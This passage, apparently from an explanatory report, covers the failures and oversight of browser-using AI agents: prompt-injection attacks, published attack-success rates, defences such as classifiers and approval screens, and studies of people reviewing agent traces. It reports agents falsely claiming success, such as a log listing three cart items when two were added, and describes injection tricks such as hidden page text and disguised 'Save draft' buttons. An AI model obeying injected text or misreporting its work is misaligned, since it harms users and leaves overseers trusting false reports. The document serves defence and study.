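| 3 | False report of success | When somebody looks for the result | Yes, unless a deadline has passed |
| 4 | Lost constraint | When the user checks the details | It depends on the cancellation terms |
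| 5 | Misread page | Often on a later summary page | Usually, before the final step |
| 6 | Wrong element | Usually at once, when the wrong page opens | Usually, unless the button sends or deletes something |
| 7 | Repeated submission | Soon, from a second receipt | Usually, by cancelling the duplicate |
| 8 | Stale state | Often at once, because the site rejects the entry | Usually |

Purchases are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. A shop may accept a return, but Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) explains that legal protection is unclear when an agent's purchase goes wrong. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment system that can show what information each party had in a disputed transaction. These records may establish what happened, but they do not determine who pays for something the user never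 approved.

The ranking leaves out crashes because they are usually the easiest failures to deal with. If an agent crashes on the age-rating page of an app listing, the app remains unsubmitted and the developer can easily see that the job is unfinished. If the agent enters a wrong answer instead, the form is complete and the agent can accurately report that it filled in every section, so nothing prompts the developer to check it again.

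In the data-broker study, the harness marked about 317 runs as successful and 39 as failed on the 356 sites that nobody had examined by hand. About 36 of the 317 were incomplete. The 39 failures were already flagged, but a person relying on the harness would have had to check all 317 reported successes to find the incomplete ones.

Crashes can do harm too. If the browser fails just after the agent presses "Pay", the user may not know whether the order went through. But the user at least knows to check, and can usually find out from the order history.

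A wrong attestation also affects people who cannot know that an agent wrote it. Muse's buyer went to Robb's home because he believed messages that appeared to come from Robb. Parents rely on an age rating in a similar way. The developer can correct the rating later, but by then a parent may have let a child use the app.

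## How can text on a web page misdirect an agent?

Agents make the mistakes described so far without anyone trying to cause them. But agents also read text from strangers, some of whom write it to misdirect agents. Prompt injection happens when an agent wrongly treats text in a page or document as instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle, and one review includes a request for any AI reading the page to mention the reviewer's cat. If the summary mentions the cat, the agent has followed an instruction from someone who had no right to give one. This is harmless, but the same weakness could lead an agent to recommend or buy a worse kettle.

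At each step, the harness combines the user's goal, the current page and the history into one long input, so the model can mistake text on the page for instructions to follow. The harness can label the text that came from the page, but the model processes all the input in the same way, and only training inclines it to follow the user's instructions and not those on the page. Programmers largely removed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data, but an LLM has no such separation.

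An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because many are legitimate. In the earlier support-address example, the agent had to follow "Enter a full address starting with https://" to save the form. An agent should follow instructions on how to fill in a field but not adopt a new goal from the page, and the difference is sometimes small. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploit that small difference by presenting a malicious instruction as a helpful step in the user's task.

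Attackers can also use text that people never see. Besides reviews and comments, Irshad and colleagues list descriptions for screen readers, the grey placeholder text in empty fields, and elements that are off-screen or fully transparent. An agent that reads the page's structure takes the names of buttons and fields from some of these places, so a page can give the agent a different label from the one people see.

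### Why a logged-in browser raises the stakes

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority and is tricked into misusing it by someone who has less. An agent in a logged-in browser fits this description well. For example, it may be able to open the user's email, which someone who writes a kettle review can't do.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading pages on another. An agent can get around this because it opens pages as the user would. It could read something on a shopping site and then act in the user's mailbox, which may receive password-reset links for other accounts. If the user is also signed in to a payment service and App Store Connect, the agent can reach money and a published app in the same session. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a browser agent can cross from one organisation to another faster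 than permissions can follow.

Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If the email misdirected one agent in a thousand, the attack would succeed about once on average. A 99.9% success rate can therefore be poor for security, even though it would be excellent for filling in forms.

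### Measured rates in 2026

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test with 110 browser environments, each containing an attack that the agent was certain to encounter. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then used the same attacks on newer models, so the testers did not adapt them to the model under test.

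Each environment allowed ten attempts, and a program checked whether each attempt succeeded. Anthropic ran the test with safeguards off and then with "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of environments where at least one succeeded.

| Model | Safeguards off | Auto mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |
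| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |

Customers should not encounter the first configuration, because Claude Cowork always runs some of the safeguards. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity. The 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred in only ten environments, where nearly three in ten attempts succeeded.

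The absence of failures in 110 environments is encouraging, but even if future attacks resembled these, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.7% of environments. Attacks designed to get past auto mode might succeed more often.

Anthropic used more adaptive attackers in other tests. An automated tool from the security company Gray Swan improves its attacks by trying them on the test scenarios. In the coding test, the tool refined its attacks against earlier Claude models, then ran unchanged against the newer ones. The computer-use test is closer to web browsing because the agent worked through a graphical interface. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1, with and without the software that screens incoming text.

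| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without screening | Success with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The stronger attacker had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Its success rate against Opus 5 without screening was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the original attacker on the same scenarios. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak.

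Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers usually do not know the exact setting and risk being detected if they keep trying. This reasoning is fair for a private company system but less reassuring for a browser extension that anyone can buy and practise attacking at home.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to apply to browsers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, direct attempts by another OpenAI model to override Sol's instructions succeeded about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

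Companies have not published enough comparable results to rank their browser agents. In a comparison of models from the first half of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

Gray Swan runs a benchmark that tests every model against the same 1,804 attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the other models, the success rate was between 24% and 53%, according to Anthropic. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

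### What each defence stops and costs

Training is the only defence that works inside the model. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions over text from other sources. This adds no extra step when the agent runs, and it can prevent an attack from affecting the agent's plans at all. But a more capable model isn't always more resistant, as Sonnet 5's results show. In tests by Irshad and colleagues on five models with openly available weights, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without an added defence.

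Nobody can inspect a trained model and confirm that it will resist a new attack. Training can also make a model distrust all page text, so that it might ignore a genuine error message or the instructions on a form.

Input classifiers screen text before the agent acts on it. They can catch an attack that the model would have followed, and a developer can improve them without retraining the model. How much they help depends on their quality. In an older browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

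A classifier can also flag harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection, and interrupt a legitimate task. In Fable 5.1, a different set of classifiers, meant to prevent misuse by users, made the agent easier for outsiders to misdirect. These classifiers detect dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when one is triggered, an older Claude model answers instead. Older models handled about 16% of the attack attempts in the browser test and accounted for 21 of the 29 that succeeded. Roughly 12% of attempts succeeded when an older model took over, compared with less than 1% otherwise. Anthropic says it is working on how these classifiers interact.

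Another approach is to separate trusted text from untrusted text, most simply by marking everything that came from a page. Microsoft calls its technique "spotlighting" and combines it with classifiers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking adds little overhead, but it works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted.

A stricter version uses two models. The first reads the page but has no tools, and might return only the price of a kettle. The second can act but never sees the page's text. A malicious page could still give a false price, but it could not instruct the second model to open the user's email. Some systems also label each piece of data with its source and check that label before using the data in an action.

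This kind of separation works well for looking up prices, but it is much harder to apply to an unfamiliar form, where the agent has to read the page to work out what to do next. As the developer restricts what the page can influence, the agent behaves more like a fixed script.

Restricting which sites an agent can visit limits what an attack can reach. A developer submitting OurDays could allow only App Store Connect and the app's own support pages, which would keep an attack away from email and banking. The default limits on logins in Anthropic's built-in browser serve the same purpose. However, the user has to predict which sites the agent will need, and the agent will stop if it needs one that isn't allowed.

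A site can be unsafe for an agent even if the agent is allowed to use it. For example, Apple's App Store Connect site displays customer reviews, which anyone who has downloaded the app can write, and a review could contain an injected instruction.

The last defence limits what the agent can do once it is on a site. A harness can make a session read-only, set a spending limit or block uploads. Auto mode, which is more flexible, uses a second classifier to check each action the agent proposes. Combined with the input classifier, this gives two chances to stop an attack. If each missed one attack in ten and their errors were unrelated, both would miss one in a hundred. But their errors may well be related, because an attack that looks like an ordinary part of the task could get past both.

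A fixed limit is more predictable than a classifier, but it blocks legitimate work. An agent that can't press "Submit for Review" can't finish an app submission, so the developer has to do it. Asking a person to approve the action is a compromise, but it works only if the approval screen accurately describes what will happen.

### Can better models solve the problem?

Claude Opus 5 alone is not immune to prompt injection, since attacks succeeded in seven of 110 environments in the September test when safeguards were off. The Decoder, however, reported that no attack on the model succeeded across 129 browser scenarios and suggested that it might have solved the problem for browsers. Anthropic employee Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted.

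Models have nevertheless improved quickly. VentureBeat reported on a test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that allowed attackers up to 200 attempts per scenario. They succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, and the computer-use test that Fable 5.1 took in September had 14 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in only two of them against Fable 5.1, though they may have used different attacks.

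Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 as well.

The results for the stronger coding attacker also support the optimists' view. Its attacks succeeded only on requests that an older model had taken over, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifiers decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so it may have received the easier ones.

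The opposing view is that developers should assume some attacks will work and should limit the harm they cause. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge and, according to The Decoder, acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Irshad and colleagues argue that attackers who adapt can get past defences that rely only on telling a model to ignore suspicious text. They favour checks that work even when the model has been fooled.

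Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access.

The case for containment is stronger where a mistake would do serious harm. A test can include only known attacks, and a better attacker can change the result a lot, as the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 shows. If the harness cannot open the user's bank account, no attack can make it do so, including one nobody has invented yet.

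Containment also does little when the harm falls within the permitted task. An agent that compares kettles must be free to recommend one, so restricting its access to email will not stop a review from biasing the recommendation. Only a model that weighs the review properly can prevent that, so developers need better models as well as containment.

### Dark patterns

A website can also steer an agent without giving it instructions, by using dark patterns like those on the data brokers' sites. Companies design these mostly to influence people, but an agent acting for a person encounters them too.

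Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon without mentioning insurance, and the airline's page has already ticked a box for travel insurance. An agent may leave the box ticked because the page presents it as the normal choice. The airline has then made a decision that belonged to the user, even though nobody injected a command. The harm is usually smaller than in a prompt injection attack, since the airline wants to sell insurance and has no interest in the user's email.

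How an agent reads a page probably affects which misleading designs influence it. A large, bright "Accept" button beside a small grey "Decline" link could influence an agent that uses screenshots. Size and colour should matter less to an agent that reads the accessibility tree, where the two appear as a button and a link with different names. Both agents would still read any misleading wording.

The agent in the data-broker study missed most cases of hidden information even though it had instructions to look for dark patterns. An agent whose task is to book a flight would probably miss more.

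Defences against prompt injection help only partly here. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions is unlikely to flag a ticked box, and site restrictions don't help when the user chose the site. A spending limit would help if the insurance pushed the total above it. The user can also ask for "no extras" at the start, which gives the agent a reason to untick the box and a requirement to check the order against before it pays.

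## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

Either the agent or the user can check for unwanted extras before payment. The agent may miss an extra for the same reason it left the box ticked. Asking the user adds a second judgement, but it takes time and helps only if the user pays attention. The table lists the main ways to involve a person, roughly from most to least demanding of their attention.

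| Form of oversight | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Follows each step and interrupts if something looks wrong | It takes as long as the task |
| Takeover | Operates the browser for a step, such as logging in | It covers only that step |
| Fixed approval gates | Approves every action of certain types | Many of the prompts concern harmless actions |
| Risk-based approval gates | Approves only actions that software rates as risky | The rating can be wrong |
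| Approving the plan | Reads and corrects a plan before the agent starts | The plan cannot cover surprises |
| Checking afterwards | Inspects the result, and perhaps the trace | It is too late to prevent an irreversible action |

The order is approximate, because checking afterwards can mean a glance at a receipt or an hour spent reading a trace.

### What current products do

Most products combine several of these forms. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a plan that the user reviews before clicking "Start Task". The agent then asks for confirmation before certain types of action and hands the browser to the user for others. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, the default in the newer side panel, safety checks replace most of those prompts.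 The third mode skips approvals. OpenAI separates permission to open a site from confirmation of what the agent does there.

| | Google auto browse | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves a plan | Yes | Only in manual mode in the older side panel | Not a documented step |
| The agent asks before | Sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening sites with very sensitive data | Every action in manual mode; granting authorisations and entering sensitive information in all modes | Opening a new site, by default; bookings, payments and other commitments |
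| The user takes over for | Final payments, terms of service, new accounts | – | Steps where the agent gets stuck |

Google's list is easy to understand, but its entry "submitting web forms" covers both a newsletter signup and a visa application. If Claude is repeatedly blocked in automatic mode, it goes back to asking about each step.

Anthropic's documentation is not entirely consistent. Its guide says that nothing pauses or checks Claude in the third mode, but also that some actions need explicit permission in every mode. The guide bans purchases outright, while other Anthropic documentation describes Claude asking before a purchase. Anyone choosing a mode for work that involves money would need to test what Claude does.

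Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds the user responsible for mistakes, including unexpected purchases. But its Ultra plan allows up to 200 tasks a day, more than anyone could watch.

For payments, OpenAI has added a stricter check called ChatGPT Wallet, announced on November 13 (OpenAI, *Mga note ng pag-release*, 2026). The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent gets a substitute payment credential, so it never sees the real card details. OpenAI warns that approval does not confirm the order, so the user still has to look for the merchant's confirmation.

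### Magentic-UI

Product documentation explains when an agent should stop, but seldom how the software determines this. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of an open-source research system from Microsoft that includes most of the forms in the first table.

Magentic-UI asks about anything unclear, then proposes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent starts. While the agent works, the user can pause it and operate its browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to try other approaches first.

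A component called the action guard decides which actions need approval. Developers give each type of action one of three labels:

- "Never irreversible", such as scrolling. The agent goes ahead.
- "Always irreversible", such as uploading a file. The user must approve it.
- "Maybe irreversible", such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether to ask.

This avoids a model call in the obvious cases, but most of the difficult decisions involve clicks, so a lot depends on the model's judgement.

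Mozannar and colleagues tested whether occasional help improves an agent's results by pairing it with a simulated user, a second model that had a written solution plan for each task. On 162 research questions, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% alone to 51.9% with the simulated user, and it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of the improvement did not come from these requests, because the simulated user also gave feedback on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none.

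In a separate study, 12 people spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to the cart, but four wanted to approve payments. Three were annoyed at having to approve changes to the plan that they had requested themselves. Five wanted the system to ask more questions, such as what their budget was, when a request was vague. All 12 were new to the system, so the study can't show which prompts they would still read after a month.

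The system's 2026 successor still stops for approval at critical points. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, the developers adjusted those points after real use so they would no longer block useful work such as filling in forms.

### A rule for when to ask

The participants' objection to the cart prompt makes sense in terms of cost. Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action costs L. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer catches a share r of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L, but asking has its own cost, c. Asking is cheaper overall when

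c + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L, or more simply, **r × p × L > c**.

If an agent has a 2% chance of making an error on a $500 payment, and a reviewer catches half of such errors, asking the reviewer prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.02 × $500 = $5. If the reviewer earns $30 an hour and the check takes two minutes, it costs $1, so the agent should ask. With the same error rate, catch rate and cost of checking, asking is worthwhile whenever the potential loss is above $100.

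These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which uses a cost of $1 throughout.

| Action | p | L | r | Expected saving | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item to the cart | 2% | $5 | 0.5 | $0.05 | No |
| Pay $500 | 2% | $500 | 0.5 | $5.00 | Yes |
| Pay $500, with an inattentive reviewer | 2% | $500 | 0.05 | $0.50 | No |

The last row doesn't justify letting the agent pay without asking, because the expected loss would still be $10. The user needs a better check, and takeover might be one. If the user made the payment personally, at a cost of $3 in time and with a 0.5% chance of error, the expected total would be $5.50, compared with $6 for approval by the attentive reviewer and $10.50 for approval by the inattentive one.

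The rule also helps decide where in a long task to ask. Suppose a form has 50 entries, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, any error would cost $500, and a reviewer catches half of errors. Asking about a single entry would cost $1 and save 25 cents on average. By the time the agent is ready to submit the form, it has a 4.9% chance of containing an error, so one check then would save about $12. Reviewing 50 entries takes longer and the reviewer may miss more, but even a check that cost $5 and caught only 30% of errors would save about $7.

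An agent should ask early when later work depends on the answer. If a product is out of stock, for instance, the agent should ask about substitutes before it fills in the rest of the order. Such questions are often more useful than requests for approval, because the user knows the answer and does not have to look for the agent's mistakes.

### Where the rule breaks down

Some losses have no obvious dollar value, such as the harm done when an agent gives a stranger the user's home address or when a false age rating misleads a parent. The rule can still help, because the user only has to decide whether the loss could plausibly exceed the $100 threshold, as it clearly could in both examples.

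That approach fails if the user counts only their own losses. The false age rating may harm a child without harming the developer. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore place checks before actions that affect people other than the user, as well as before consequential changes and when uncertainty is high.

The probability of error is also hard to estimate. Benchmarks measure how often agents finish whole tasks, not how often they press a particular button by mistake, and an attacker can make an error far more likely on one page than on another.

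Frequent prompts cause a different problem, because each one can make the user less attentive to the others. Suppose an agent asks about the $500 payment and also about nine smaller actions, each with a possible loss of $120. If the user catches half the errors, each smaller prompt saves $1.20 and costs $1, so all nine pass the test. But if ten prompts make the user careless and r falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the payment prompt saves $3 and each of the others saves only 72 cents. Together, they save $9.48 and cost $10. The user would be better off with no prompts, and much better off with only the payment prompt, which saves $4 after its cost when r is 0.5.

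A designer therefore can't judge each prompt separately. Removing one that barely passes the test may improve the more important ones. In practice, r may differ greatly from the values used here, and it probably depends on the person, the screen and the time of day.

### Where to stop in an app submission

Submitting an app takes many small entries and a few decisions that matter, so most of the work needs no separate approval. An error in the description might have a 5% chance of occurring and cost $10 to fix. With r at 0.5, a prompt about it would save 25 cents. The agent can fill in the descriptive parts of the listing without stopping, and the developer can review them together. The remaining stops would come in this order:

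1. **Login and agreements.** The developer takes over.
2. **The app's identity.** If the preferred name is unavailable, the agent asks for another. It then shows the name, bundle ID and access setting together before clicking "Create".
3. **Attestations.** The developer answers these, with evidence from the agent. Choosing an answer is safer than approving one the agent has already filled in, since a plausible answer is easy to accept.
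4. **"Submit for Review".** The agent shows the selected build, version, price, release setting and attestations on one screen and waits for approval.
5. **Release.** If the developer chose manual release, the agent asks again before making the approved app public.

Automatic release has no step 5, so the screen in step 4 should make that clear. If the release setting had a 1% chance of being wrong and an early launch would cost $1,000, including the setting in the review would save an average of $5.

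This division doesn't fit existing products perfectly. An agent that asks before submitting any web form might stop at every "Save" button in App Store Connect. One that asks only before commitments would probably stop at "Submit for Review", but it might change the release setting, which is easy to reverse, without asking.

### A login permits more than the task

Approval gates control when an agent uses the access its logins give it, and that access usually goes far beyond what the user requested. For example, Shi and DiFranzo point out that a request to "update the project" does not authorise an agent to edit a coworker's record or read an unrelated message, although the user's login may allow both. Single sign-on can also give the agent access to systems the user never had in mind.

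Approving a whole website can give an agent more access than its task needs. A developer with twenty apps might let an agent use App Store Connect to update one of them, but the login would also give it access to the other nineteen. Anthropic warns that if a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude may take unintended actions anywhere on it. If the site allows it, an account with access to only one app would be a better limit.

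Google's auto browse can reach every site where the user is signed in, although Google says it restricts the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task. Magentic-UI runs a separate browser without the user's sessions. Users can also list permitted sites, and the agent must ask before visiting any other. OpenAI tells users of its Chrome extension to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue.

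When OpenAI launched its cloud browser in July 2026, it avoided the problem by not allowing logins at all. The browser worked only on public pages, and a task stopped if a site required a password. On August 25, OpenAI added a way to sign in without showing the password to the model:

1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A separate model checks the request, and the place where the information will go, for signs of phishing.
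3. The user sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user enters the username and password in a secure form, which sends them straight to the remote browser.
5. ChatGPT continues in the signed-in session.

OpenAI does not store the password, but the browser keeps the cookies that maintain the session. Not storing the password protects it from an attacker, who could otherwise use it from another computer or try it on other sites. It does not limit what the agent can do once signed in, so an attacker who misdirects the agent through a malicious page can misuse the account without learning the password.

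The agent also stays signed in after a task ends. After Voorhees signed in to two sites on his iPhone, he could use the same sessions from his Mac. This is convenient, but a later, unrelated task may begin with those accounts already open. Notebookcheck explains that users cannot sign the agent out through the website and have to clear its data in ChatGPT's settings. It would be sensible to do this after a sensitive task.

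Technical faults can also prevent a person from taking over. In Voorhees's test, the cloud browser sometimes prompted him to take control, but the interface was frozen or the login panel never appeared.

### Making the approval screen match the action

Even a careful reviewer can approve the wrong action if the approval screen describes it incorrectly. Irshad and colleagues give the example of a bank page with a button labelled "Save draft". The user wants to save a transfer as a draft, but hidden fields in the form make the button send $5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary approval screen might show "The assistant wants to: Save draft. Approve?", and the money is sent when the user approves. Security researchers call this type of attack "Lies-in-the-Loop".

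This happens because the description comes from the button's label, which the page controls, or from the model, which the page can influence. Irshad and colleagues write this as σ = f(ℓ, m), where σ is the description, ℓ is the label and m is the model's text. Their alternative, the Verifiable Action Card, uses σ = g(θ(a), I), where θ(a) is the real details of the action, such as the recipient and amount, and I is the user's original instruction.

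Before the agent presses a button that would commit the user to something, ordinary code reads the form behind the button to find the destination, recipient, amount and any file. It then checks whether the user's instruction mentioned that recipient and amount. The browser displays what the code found outside the web page, where the page cannot alter it, and makes "Deny" the most prominent choice. In the bank example, the browser would show a transfer of $5,000 to an unfamiliar recipient and flag it as risky.

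A page could also change the recipient after the user approves, so the browser compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if either differs.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, with several models. The table combines the results.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
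| No approval | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary approval screen | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The ordinary screen hardly helped. The test used a program in place of a human reviewer, and the program rejected every action that the card flagged as risky. The 0% result shows that the card flagged the attacks that reached it, but not that a tired person would have read the warning. The card produced almost as many prompts as the ordinary screen, although routine ones needed only a single tap.

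The card would need changes for an app submission. It looks for recipients, amounts and files, so it might not show the release setting or an age-rating answer. The code also detects commitments mainly by looking for forms and submit buttons, so it could miss a page that sends data another way. Even if the card displayed the age rating correctly, it would not show whether the rating was true.

The principle is still useful for existing products. OpenAI's cloud browser asks for confirmation in the chat, where the model probably writes the description of the action. ChatGPT Wallet shows more specific details, but it is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether they come from the pending payment or from the agent. OpenAI has advised users to check the website, recipient, date and price before confirming an action. This is much safer if users can check these details on the page itself.

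### The reduced-supervision paradox

Someone who watches every step can stop a mistake as it happens. Shi and DiFranzo argue that agents are valuable largely because nobody has to do this, but that the agents' work still needs checking. The harness then has to limit the agent's authority, record its actions, stop it at the right moment, check the result and support repairs. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox, because the less people watch, the more they depend on controls they may know little about.

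A particular concern is that developers may treat a good trace as a control. A trace can show exactly how an agent cancelled a customer's booking, but it does not restore the booking or give the customer a way to complain. A check after the agent has made a payment or sent a message also comes too late to prevent the action.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources to see how well developers document these controls. The sources were 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical guides and governance frameworks. The table shows how many sources clearly described each function.

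| Function | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Another 40 sources partly described a check before consequential actions. Many sources mentioned human review or safeguards without explaining when the review happened or what the reviewer saw.

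These counts are weaker evidence about the systems themselves, because the systems may have unpublished controls. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they chose the sources for their detail and that one person did most of the classification. Some of the gaps are unsurprising, since there is little reason for a paper that tests agents on copied websites to describe a complaints process.

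Product documentation from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describes when their agents should ask a person, but it is less helpful about what happens after a mistake. Google explains how to stop auto browse or take over from it, but not how to undo an action it has completed. ChatGPT Wallet is a partial exception because purchases keep the card's usual protections in qualifying disputes. However, those protections cover only the cardholder, not other people harmed by the agent's action.

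## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they review its work?

The earlier calculations assumed that an attentive reviewer catches half of an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured how well people catch these errors in three studies of Microsoft's Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with AI agents.

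### Errors that people and agents missed together

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent. The researchers checked each result by hand and left out attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
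| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family's four visits to an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, but the cart held only two. The participant reviewed the agent's work by reading this log, and believed it. Opening the cart would have revealed the mistake.

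In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing but decided that five out of six was good enough, and the researchers did not count that attempt as wrong.

The aquarium task went worst. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, the kind of invented value reviewers most need to catch. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and chose to trust it anyway.

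### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one completed, and the assumptions the agent had made. One assumption was that a buyer of museum memberships did not want to bring guests.

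Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged finished tasks. With each design they saw two wrong results and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong results | Correct verdicts on right results | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

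The specification looks best, but each design had its own tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants also spent the longest on the specification and opened the full trace most often with it, which could explain part of its advantage.

The researchers wrote all three summaries by hand from the agent's trace, so the summaries could repeat errors in the trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the specification showed a tick. A specification for the pizza order would have ticked off all three items.

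### A faster review that caught no more errors

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification and the full trace in one interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results in each set were wrong.

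The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the individual values), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong result took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the 41-second gap by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The reported value is negative (−0.65) because the time fell.

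| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts, all results | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A study of 12 people can establish little. The first two intervals include zero, so the new interface may have had no effect on speed or accuracy, and the third only just excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculations for speed and confidence treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people.

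The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting all 24 right results instead of 22. In this sample, the new interface did not help participants catch more errors, and those who missed one were more confident than with the old interface.

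The catch rate of 13 in 24 is close to the one half assumed earlier, but the rate in everyday review is probably lower. Participants knew that their job was to find errors and had about five minutes for each result. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not do that in ordinary use.

### Why reviewers miss errors

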